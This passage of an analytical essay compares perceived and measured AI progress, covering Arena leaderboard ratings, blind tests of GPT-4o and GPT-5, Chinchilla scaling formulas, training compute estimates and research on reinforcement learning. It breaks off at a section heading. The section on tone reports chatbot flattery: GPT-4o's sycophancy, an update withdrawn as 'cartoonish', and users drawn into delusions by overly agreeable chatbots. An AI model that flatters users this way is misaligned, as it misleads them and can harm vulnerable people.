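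Harder requests can make a difference visible. In October 2025, GPT-5 had 1,437 points for text in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, 14 fewer than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the website-building ranking, GPT-5 came first with 1,476 points, 74 more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro would win 52% of the votes between the two on text, but GPT-5 would win 60% on websites. A reviewer at Android Authority also saw a difference after giving GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same request for a web app. GPT-5's version looked like a real website, while GPT-4o's looked like a starting point for one.

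Programming questions don't always reveal large differences between models, though. On Arena's software and IT prompts, the leading model scores 1,549 points and the model in 15th place scores 1,527, a gap of 22 points. Across all text prompts, the gap between first and 15th is 34 points. If large differences were just hard to see in everyday questions, we might expect a wider gap on software prompts. Many of the software prompts may be short questions that every leading model answers well, but Arena's ratings alone can't confirm this.

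### Tone and formatting

GPT-5 changed ChatGPT's manner as well as its abilities. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, funded and ran a double-blind study in which 490 evaluators held 850 conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5's fast model. The conversations were about matters such as personal problems and casual topics, and Surge AI deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and rated 9% as ties.

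Surge AI called this a "clear preference" for GPT-4o, which is too strong. People preferred GPT-4o in about 408 conversations and the other model in about 366. If people had no preference and the conversations were independent, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won 53% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 19 points on Arena's scale.

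The evaluators found GPT-4o too flattering in 9% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2%. When one evaluator described struggling with dating, GPT-4o offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback, which the evaluator found more useful. Another thought that GPT-5 met a "need for logic" but not a "desire for connection". OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering, so some users were objecting to a change that OpenAI counted as an improvement.

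An anonymous developer built a public website for the same comparison. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that the site asked both models for short answers without formatting, because otherwise people could easily guess which was which. The site used GPT-5's fast model. A slight majority of users who posted their results preferred GPT-5.

This is weak evidence, since people chose whether to post, and one person's result means little. Someone with no preference has about a 50% chance of splitting 20 rounds 12 to 8 or more unevenly. Still, if GPT-5's fast model had been much better at everyday answers and only its manner had put people off, it should have won clearly once the formatting was removed. Its manner probably explains some of the anger at GPT-5, but there is little sign that it kept people from noticing a large improvement in everyday conversation.

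Changes in manner can also improve a model's reputation. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o ranks 236th on Arena, but a ChatGPT version from March 2025 ranks 101st, above GPT-5. Epoch AI's score for GPT-4o rose by only about half a point between May and November 2024. Epoch has no score for the March version, which may also have become more capable, but its rise on Arena looks much larger than any gain the benchmarks recorded. In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw another update to GPT-4o because users found its flattery "cartoonish".

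After the complaints about GPT-5, OpenAI promised to make it warmer and offered four optional personalities. Some users probably liked ChatGPT better afterwards, but that wouldn't mean it had become better at solving problems.

### Answers that users can't check

Someone who doesn't know a subject may be unable to tell which of two expert answers is right. A reader of Obsolete asked, "if a model were smarter than me, how could I tell?" and wondered how anyone would notice if it then became twice as smart. In the formula for blind votes, q is close to 1/2 in this case.

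The reader considered GPT-5 a great advance and credited it with interpreting brain scans and sketching a proof in number theory. But people who can't follow such answers can't easily tell how good they are, so they may overrate a model as easily as they underrate it. VentureBeat described a man who spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT and became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Even the experienced programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

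People also don't always need to understand an answer to judge the result. A shop owner can see whether a new website takes orders without reading its code. This explanation therefore works best for advanced mathematics, medicine and other subjects where mistakes can stay hidden for a long time.

Some improvements are easy to miss because they consist of mistakes that no longer happen. Arena found this problem in its ranking of AI agents, which included a score for how well a model responds to correction. Until September 2026, that score counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time earned nothing. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that the newest models needed fewer corrections and that the old score didn't capture this advantage. Arena now judges every reply it can. Users may miss the same advantage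 if they remember a model's failures but not the many requests it handled without trouble.

### How far to trust the votes

Arena's voters choose to take part and write their own prompts, so they may not represent ChatGPT's users. They also usually vote soon after reading, so a rating reflects what they liked at that moment, before they could discover that a recipe fails or that a legal argument cites the wrong law.

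The layout can influence the vote too. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two models. It found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In May it corrected for both biases by adding a term for each to the formula:

log-odds of a vote for A = (R_A − R_B) × ln(10)/400 + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂

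R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and x₁ and x₂ indicate whether each bias applies. The program uses the votes to estimate β₁, β₂ and the ratings together. If the left-hand answer wins too often whichever model wrote it, β₁ accounts for the excess and the ratings stay roughly correct.

This works for biases that Arena has identified and can measure. Flattery and false confidence are much harder to correct for, because a program can't easily tell whether an answer's confident tone was justified. The new comparisons also contain longer and harder prompts and more programming, so what the ratings measure has changed somewhat since 2025. Comparing two models' ratings from the same day is safer than comparing today's rating with one from last year.

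### What happened with later models

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and by then it had excellent benchmark scores to support that description. The first response was more mixed. In *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, Hale (2026) called the model a major upgrade for businesses but noted that experts had concerns.

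Arena added GPT-6 Astra to its text ranking on 11 September. In late November the model was outside the top 15, although Arena had tested it at maximum effort. It did better on software and IT prompts, where it came 15th with 1,527 points. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored two points more and typically cost $0.01 per task, while GPT-6 Astra cost $0.24.

Arena's voters saw both answers together and GPT-6 Astra was running at full strength, so memory, frequent releases and weak default models can't explain this result. The prompts may have been too easy for its advantages to matter, voters may have preferred another model's manner, or they may not have recognised the better answer. GPT-6 Astra may also be no better than its rivals at most of what people ask on Arena. The Arena result doesn't cast doubt on its 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, since very few visitors ask about research mathematics on a chat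 website.

In October OpenAI changed how ChatGPT presents its answers. Wheatley (2026), in *With GPT-6, ChatGPT's responses are much more visually appealing and interactive*, reports that GPT-6 models can add graphics, forms, charts and buttons when they seem useful. When someone asked how to put together a seven-speed bicycle, ChatGPT showed a visual breakdown of the parts, with a button for learning more about each one. A recipe for roast lamb recalculated the ingredients when the user changed the number of guests.

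A user could easily mistake the interface for a large gain in intelligence, although a company could add much of it to an older model. Google had introduced a similar feature with Gemini 3 a year earlier. The interface may still be a real improvement for someone trying to cook dinner, but FrontierMath and the ECI don't measure that kind of improvement, and a blind test that strips out formatting wouldn't detect it at all.

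Claude Mythos Preview's measured ability is harder to compare with how much people liked it. In April 2026 the model led ten models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI with a score of 159.2, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. But Epoch AI's September data don't include it, and it isn't among the top 15 in Arena's November text ranking.

### Being impressed and being worried

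Public concern about AI is poor evidence that people have noticed better models, although concern and awareness did seem to rise together after GPT-4 came out. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly about the risk to humanity, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in the most advanced research. Obsolete attributes this alarm largely to a sense that AI was further along than most people had realised.

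In 2025 some of the concern was instead about chatbots' effects on their users. VentureBeat reported that mental health experts were documenting users who had developed delusions after long conversations with overly agreeable chatbots. GPT-4o's flattery caused concern even though other models were far ahead of it on benchmarks. How much a person worries about a chatbot's effect on a lonely friend need not depend on how intelligent they think it is or how well it programs.

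Opinion surveys should ask people how they feel about AI separately from whether they have noticed models improve. More people might worry about AI after a more capable model is released, but they might also worry after a lawsuit, layoffs or a higher electricity bill. The most useful survey for judging progress would regularly ask the same people which model they use and which of their tasks it can now do that it couldn't do before.

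### The users may have been right

Another possible explanation is that the newer models were not much better at everyday conversation in 2025. That October, LMArena gave GPT-4o 1,440 points, o3 1,439 and GPT-5 at high effort 1,437, which is effectively a tie. Many users also wanted things that benchmarks hardly cover. One Reddit user quoted by VentureBeat accepted that GPT-5 was much better for research and coding, but found GPT-4o much better for inventing stories and characters.

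Benchmarks favour work with answers that are easy to check, which is a reason to be cautious about their results. GPT-5 excelled at competition mathematics but failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A user who expected a model with such high mathematics scores to be good at everything had reason to feel let down.

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was nearly invisible in casual chat but large when experts judged harder work. In OpenAI's GDPval, GPT-5 matched or beat human professionals at office tasks about three times as often as GPT-4o did, and the judges knew the work well enough to evaluate it. Although OpenAI designed the test, the result doesn't fit the view that GPT-5 was no real advance.

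Many GPT-4o users were probably right about their own conversations, and critics were probably wrong to treat those conversations as evidence about AI progress in general. Most of the gap between perceived and measured progress exists because people ask easy questions and use fast models. Tone explains much of the anger but less of the gap, and it can make a model seem better as easily as worse.

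A better test would have people bring tasks from their own work and do some with an old model and some with a new one, without knowing which model they were using. They would judge the results immediately and again a few weeks later, after using them. If the new model did clearly better only in the second round, people would have been missing a real improvement. If it did no better in either round, the benchmarks would have overstated its usefulness, at least for those people and tasks.

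## Does more training still make models better?

Many people who found GPT-5 disappointing concluded that companies could no longer improve their models by training them more. To judge whether they were right, we need to know how much more training GPT-5 got than its predecessors and how much improvement the extra training should have produced. For pretraining, researchers had a formula for the expected improvement a year before GPT-4 came out.

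### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted this formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always know which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

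Training compute is roughly 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can spend a larger budget on a bigger model, more text, or both. Hoffmann and colleagues found it best to increase both in about the same proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less text with the same compute.

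For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632, or 1.937. With a hundred times the compute, a model can have ten times as many parameters and train on ten times as much text. The size term then falls to 0.0382 and the text term to 0.0856, which lowers the loss by 0.12, or about 6%, to 1.814.

The published constants are slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding the constants for publication had made the predictions worse. Their fit puts the floor, E, higher, at 1.82.

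| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 1.848 |

With either set of constants, the second hundredfold rise lowers the loss by at most half as much as the first. The scaling law predicts these diminishing returns, so the fact that each improvement takes more training than the last isn't evidence that the law has broken down.

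A loss clearly higher than the formula predicted would indicate a break in the trend, though even then the formula might be at fault. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Chinchilla's formula on the original data and found that it described the whole set well but predicted large runs from small ones poorly, especially when the gap in compute was large. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed a slight curve in the data that the formula leaves out.

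Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often train a small model on far more text than that because small models cost less to run. The resulting model has a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved because of this business decision, not because scaling failed.

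### From loss to abilities

Because the loss is a logarithm, a 6% reduction is a bigger improvement than it sounds. A fall of 0.123 means that the model gives the actual next token a probability about 13% higher on average. These gains multiply, so over 100 tokens the model gives the actual passage about 200,000 times the probability it did before. With the corrected constants, the factor is still more than 6,000.

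We can't translate a lower loss into exam marks, because the loss averages over every token. Most tokens in a web page have little to do with mathematics or programming, so two models with the same loss can have quite different skills. If a task needs many correct tokens in a row, the loss can also fall steadily for a long time before the model first completes the task.

OpenAI reported that it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Predicting what the model would be able to do was harder. *Pretraining Scaling Laws* (2025) fits formulas directly to the share of problems a model solves instead of to its loss. The formulas' constants, and how predictable the results are, depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. A company can therefore predict the loss of a large run almost exactly and still be surprised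 by what the model can do.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might not beat earlier models at programming. A month later Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told a conference that pretraining "as we know it" would end. His argument was about the supply of text and the Orion report was about an existing model, though people often cite the two together.

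OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It's the closest thing to a public test of scale alone, because it was much larger than GPT-4 and didn't reason at length before answering.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how much larger GPT-4.5's training run was than GPT-4's. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to spread the run over several computing clusters. Epoch AI estimates a threefold rise, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 to 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. But Epoch appears to have inferred the second figure from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, a method that misses by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using that figure to judge whether the scores were as high as the compute predicted would also be circular. Tenfold is the better guess, although it was the team's goal rather than a measured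 increase.

A tenfold rise is half of a hundredfold step on a logarithmic scale, so people who expected a full generation's improvement expected too much. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

Comparing models that differ in little besides size helps show how many points to expect from ten times the compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released over eight months in 2024, and concluded that GPT-4.5 was on the trend for ten times GPT-4's compute or slightly above it. The result is similar on the ECI. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 53 times the compute of the smallest and scores 13.6 points higher in Epoch AI's data, or about 8 points per tenfold increase. Between the two largest models, the gain was only 4 or 5 points per tenfold increase.

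GPT-4.5's 11-point gain is larger than either rate predicts. Some of it must come from two years of better data and training methods, so we can't attribute all of it to scale. But if more pretraining had stopped improving models, we should have seen that in GPT-4.5, and we don't.

GPT-4.5 did badly as a product. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices Lockwood lists for GPT-4o. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at programming than Anthropic's much smaller October 2024 model, nicknamed "Claude 3.6 Sonnet". He believes this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

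In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was far cheaper than GPT-4.5 and has practically the same ECI score, 137.5. Even GPT-4.1 mini came within two points. OpenAI announced at the same time that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July, less than five months after its launch, though the model stayed in ChatGPT for much longer. More pretraining had made GPT-4.5 better, but OpenAI had found cheaper ways to make a model equally good.

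xAI's Grok-3 is a more extreme case. Epoch AI lists it as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts it at about 22 times GPT-4's compute. It scores 139.1 on the ECI, two points more than the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, which isn't on Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If DeepSeek did stay below that line, xAI used at least 46 times as much compute for those two points. Comparing models from different companies says as much about their methods as about scale, and xAI's were evidently less efficient.

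### GPT-5 was probably a smaller training run

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier whole-number version of GPT had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

According to Epoch, until 2024 companies typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Then, with reasoning models, a little more reinforcement learning could replace a lot of pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on further training could now match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training.

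OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on a large model are slow, good training problems take months to collect, and Anthropic was winning over programmers. Epoch also suspects that OpenAI had meant GPT-4.5 to be GPT-5.

All of this is inferred from outside the companies. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate, based on limited data, that varies between benchmarks. The estimate counts only the final training run. A company can also use a large model to write training text for a small one, and then it isn't obvious which model's compute to count. Meanwhile, total spending on development was rising. Epoch puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*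 reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments.

To keep up the old pattern of a hundredfold increase in training compute, GPT-5 would have needed more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data centre in the world in December 2025 could do the equivalent of just over 20 GPT-4 runs a month. A run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have occupied all of it for almost five months, and OpenAI had to finish GPT-5 before August 2025, so the equipment for a hundredfold step hardly existed when GPT-5 was trained.

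OpenAI didn't scale up GPT-5, so its results can't show whether scaling still works. If anything, they suggest that reinforcement learning works well, since GPT-5 scores 12 ECI points above GPT-4.5 after less training. The sceptics can still point out that OpenAI chose not to build a larger model.

### Pretraining since GPT-5

Google released Gemini 3 Pro three months after GPT-5. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project who co-wrote the Chinchilla study, credited much of the improvement to pretraining and wrote on X that there were "no walls in sight". The model scores 7 ECI points above the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large gain for five months. Google didn't publish the model's training compute, so Vinyals may have meant better pretraining rather than more of it.

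Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that it could now match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. These are the company's own measurements, but they show how scaling laws can be used to compare training methods. Each law assumes fixed methods, and better methods shift the whole curve.

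Forum posts give parameter counts in the trillions and precise-looking FLOP figures for Claude Mythos, but they don't name a source, so these are rumours. We know more about Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending includes the cost of serving customers, and we can't use it to work out the size of any one training run.

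Epoch predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. A year later, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest so far, which is consistent with that prediction. Astra did far better than GPT-5 on work ranging from FrontierMath to freelance jobs. OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Still, more training overall was followed by much better models, at a scale where several newspapers had expected it to stop helping.

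### Will developers run out of text?

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens, and each hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as many. Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, to within a factor of three. That would be enough for a run of roughly 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1,300 times the compute Epoch estimated for GPT-4. Developers who train small models on extra text will run out sooner. Repeating text delays this a little, and Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia more than three times.

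Sutskever had this problem in mind when he called data "the fossil fuel of AI". SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* replies that the supply isn't fixed, because companies will pay people to make more data. Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which supply expert answers and training problems, each have annual revenue above $1 billion.

Paying experts to write training data works for reinforcement learning, where a few thousand good problems can improve a model a lot. But it can't replace the internet as a source of training text. Even at one cent a word, far less than an expert earns, $1 billion buys 100 billion words, about a tenth of what Chinchilla was trained on in 2022.

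At a conference in late 2025, someone asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, whether pretraining data was running out. According to notes by an attendee, gdymind, Dean didn't quite believe it was, because Gemini had used only part of the available video. It's unclear, though, whether a model learns as much from video as from books. Dean also said that text from weaker models, which now fills much of the internet, can make a new model worse.

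Models can write training text, and this synthetic data is most useful where its correctness can be checked automatically. A program can test whether generated code runs or a proof is valid and discard what fails, but no comparable test exists for history essays. One trader in Doucet's betting market on GPT-5 guessed that Orion's troubles came from training on 50 to 100 trillion tokens of text written by GPT-4, but this is another rumour.

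The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest models will be short of training text by a factor of 4 in 2028 and 15 in 2031. Partly for that reason, it expects the step from 2028 to 2031 to be about 1.5 times smaller than the step from 2026 to 2028. The inputs are guesses, but it seems about right that a shortage of text would make each step smaller rather than suddenly halt progress.

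### How far reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning had no equivalent of the Chinchilla formula until Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one. They spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time training models on mathematics problems and fitted this curve to the results:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

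R_0 is the share of problems the model solves before training starts, and R_C is the share it solves after training with compute C. A is the ceiling that R_C approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

In one set of fits, B was about 2. With that value, the model gets half of the possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times that compute and 99% at ten times. Someone who started watching at three times C_mid would see the gains level off and might conclude that reinforcement learning could do little more to improve the model.

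The curve predicts well, at least for this kind of training. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the second half followed it closely.

But the ceiling depends on the model, the training method and the set of problems. In one comparison, calculating the model's output probabilities more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write longer reasoning during training slowed its improvement at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller one's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Any such curve has to flatten eventually, since no model can solve more than 100% of a fixed set of problems, but a company can write harder problems once its model has mastered the existing ones.

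Companies reported steadier gains from training in 2026. Microsoft AI (2026) describes log-linear gains for MAI-Thinking-1 over many thousands of training steps, meaning that each doubling of training added about the same number of points. Meta describes the same pattern for Muse Spark, including on tasks that weren't in its training.

This doesn't contradict Khatri and colleagues, because the middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derived both shapes as approximations to the same process. How well each shape predicted later training depended on the training problems and the test. A company that sees a straight line knows it hasn't reached the ceiling, but can't tell how far away it is.

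Reinforcement learning has also used little compute compared with pretraining, but that can't last. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, it took only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, an increase of about 9%. The next tenfold rise takes it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. In September 2025 Epoch cited an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every four months, and thought that such growth could hardly continue for much more than a year. After that, reinforcement learning has to compete with other parts of the budget for money.

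### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or draw them out?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces. If the base model, the one that comes out of pretraining, never solves a certain problem, there is no correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning may therefore teach a model nothing new and just make its better answers more frequent.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether reinforcement learning extends what they can solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models trained with reinforcement learning clearly beat their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion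 parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 60% and never solves the second. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

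The benchmarks check only final answers, so lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one correct line of reasoning.

Several newer results agree with them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 problems that a small model got wrong before the training and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from brief training came from learning to lay out answers properly, though longer training added a modest improvement in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt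 score by 2.1 points but lowered its score at 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that the method "sharpens" a model without expanding its abilities, but the drop is weak evidence for this because it would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test such as a year's AIME.

Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of more training depends on the task. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and in mathematics the base models usually scored higher than the trained ones, as Yue and colleagues had found. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

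They also compared the models' methods. After training, a model tried fewer different approaches to each question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet about one in eight of its answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in any of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the approach was new, because the base model might have used it in a seventeenth answer. Cheng and colleagues attribute both patterns to a change in how often the model uses each approach. The model solves more problems if training makes a rare but correct approach more common, and fewer if training suppresses one.

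The evidence for new abilities is strongest for agents, which act in many steps and use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the result in mathematics. The agent improved mostly in how it combined the information it had found, and little in what it searched for. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. That is weaker evidence, because the base models in Yue's study often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up.

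Training can make a model capable of a long task just by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. If a base model gets each of 20 steps right half the time, it will finish the whole task about once in a million attempts. Training that makes each step 95% reliable raises the success rate to 36%.

For the same reason, I'm not convinced by the theoretical version of the sceptics' argument. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review that treats the dispute as unresolved, gives a proof that these methods can't make progress on a problem if the base model never produces a correct answer. But language models give every possible text some probability, however small, so "never" means "too rarely to turn up in training". Yue and colleagues themselves note that even random typing would produce the right answer with enough attempts.

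There are also ways around the limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model can gain new kinds of reasoning by learning from a stronger model's answers, which helps a company that is catching up more than one that already has the strongest model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can itself take a model beyond its base model if the training problems come in a planned order (a curriculum).

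Nearly all of these experiments used small open models and far less training than the leading companies can afford. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat them on GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI doesn't release its base models. The dispute still matters for forecasting, because to the extent that reinforcement learning brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, it can't make up for weak pretraining forever, and a company that wants to keep improving its models will have to pay for both.

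## What evidence would show that training has reached a plateau?

People who said in 2025 that AI had "hit a wall" could have meant four different things. Evidence against one often isn't evidence against the others, so it helps to separate them before looking for a test.

### Four meanings of "hitting a wall"

The mildest version of the plateau claim is that each improvement takes more compute than the last, which is true and is what scaling laws predict. With ordinary diminishing returns, the loss of each new model matches the forecast, and models keep improving steadily as long as companies keep multiplying their training compute. Slower progress over time is not enough to establish a plateau, because progress would also slow if companies stopped raising their budgets, even if training worked as well as ever.

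If pretraining had reached a plateau, larger runs on more text would produce base models hardly better than earlier ones. Reinforcement learning could still improve the finished models, mainly on tasks whose answers a program can check, so models should improve more in mathematics and programming than in anything else. Newport's New Yorker article made roughly this argument.

If all training that changes a model's weights had reached a plateau, new models would do no better than old ones when both reason at the same length, make the same number of attempts and use the same scaffold. Scores could still rise for years because companies could use more computation per answer and build better tools, but each answer would cost more and more.

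If whole systems reached a plateau, longer reasoning and better tools would also stop improving results. Time horizons and the share of freelance projects that models complete would level off, regardless of spending.

A new record on a hard benchmark refutes only the claim that whole systems have stopped improving. Obsolete's long list of rising scores was a good answer to the headline about AI progress slowing down, but a weaker one to Newport, who already accepted that further training could raise scores on particular tasks.

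Better training methods also count as weight-based training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast that compute falls. Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. At such rates, a company that never raised its training budget could still train a better model every year, which would not be a plateau in training.

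### How to isolate what the weights contribute

To find out whether new weights are better, you can give the old and new models the same tasks in the same scaffold, with the same number of attempts, and test both at several lengths of reasoning. You can then plot each model's score against the inference compute it used per task. Using more compute per answer moves a model along its own curve, while better weights raise the curve, so that the new model scores higher with the same compute or needs less compute for the same score.

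A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem of a certain kind, and a program can recognise a correct answer. With four independent attempts at each problem, the model would solve 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, without further training. The scaffold can affect the score as much, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

Some public comparisons come close to this design. From OpenAI's charts of score against tokens, Ord (2025) estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. GPT-5 therefore scored higher than o3 with the same number of tokens, so its gains did not come only from using more.

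On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes, with both times estimated by simulation. Astra can't have gained those seven points just by working longer. But minutes don't measure computation, and Astra may do more of it per token. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much for Astra's tokens as for Sol's. It also found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. Prices are an imperfect substitute for compute because they include each company's profit margin.

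A model with N parameters needs roughly 2N FLOP for each token it writes, so a model ten times as large can write only a tenth as many tokens with the same inference compute. Comparing two models at equal tokens tests whether the larger one has better weights, but only a comparison at equal compute tests whether those weights are good enough to make up for writing fewer tokens. A larger model could easily do better at equal tokens and worse at equal compute, and a company might then stop building such models even though more training still made them better.

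A single rising curve of performance against compute can also mislead. These charts usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that on such a chart OpenAI's o1 is hard to tell apart from brute force. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% with ten attempts, 63% with 100 and nearly 100% with 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, these results form an S-curve with a nearly straight middle, although the model does not get better at using its computation. The distance between two models' curves is more informative than the slope of either.

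### Ord's argument that inference compute did most of the work

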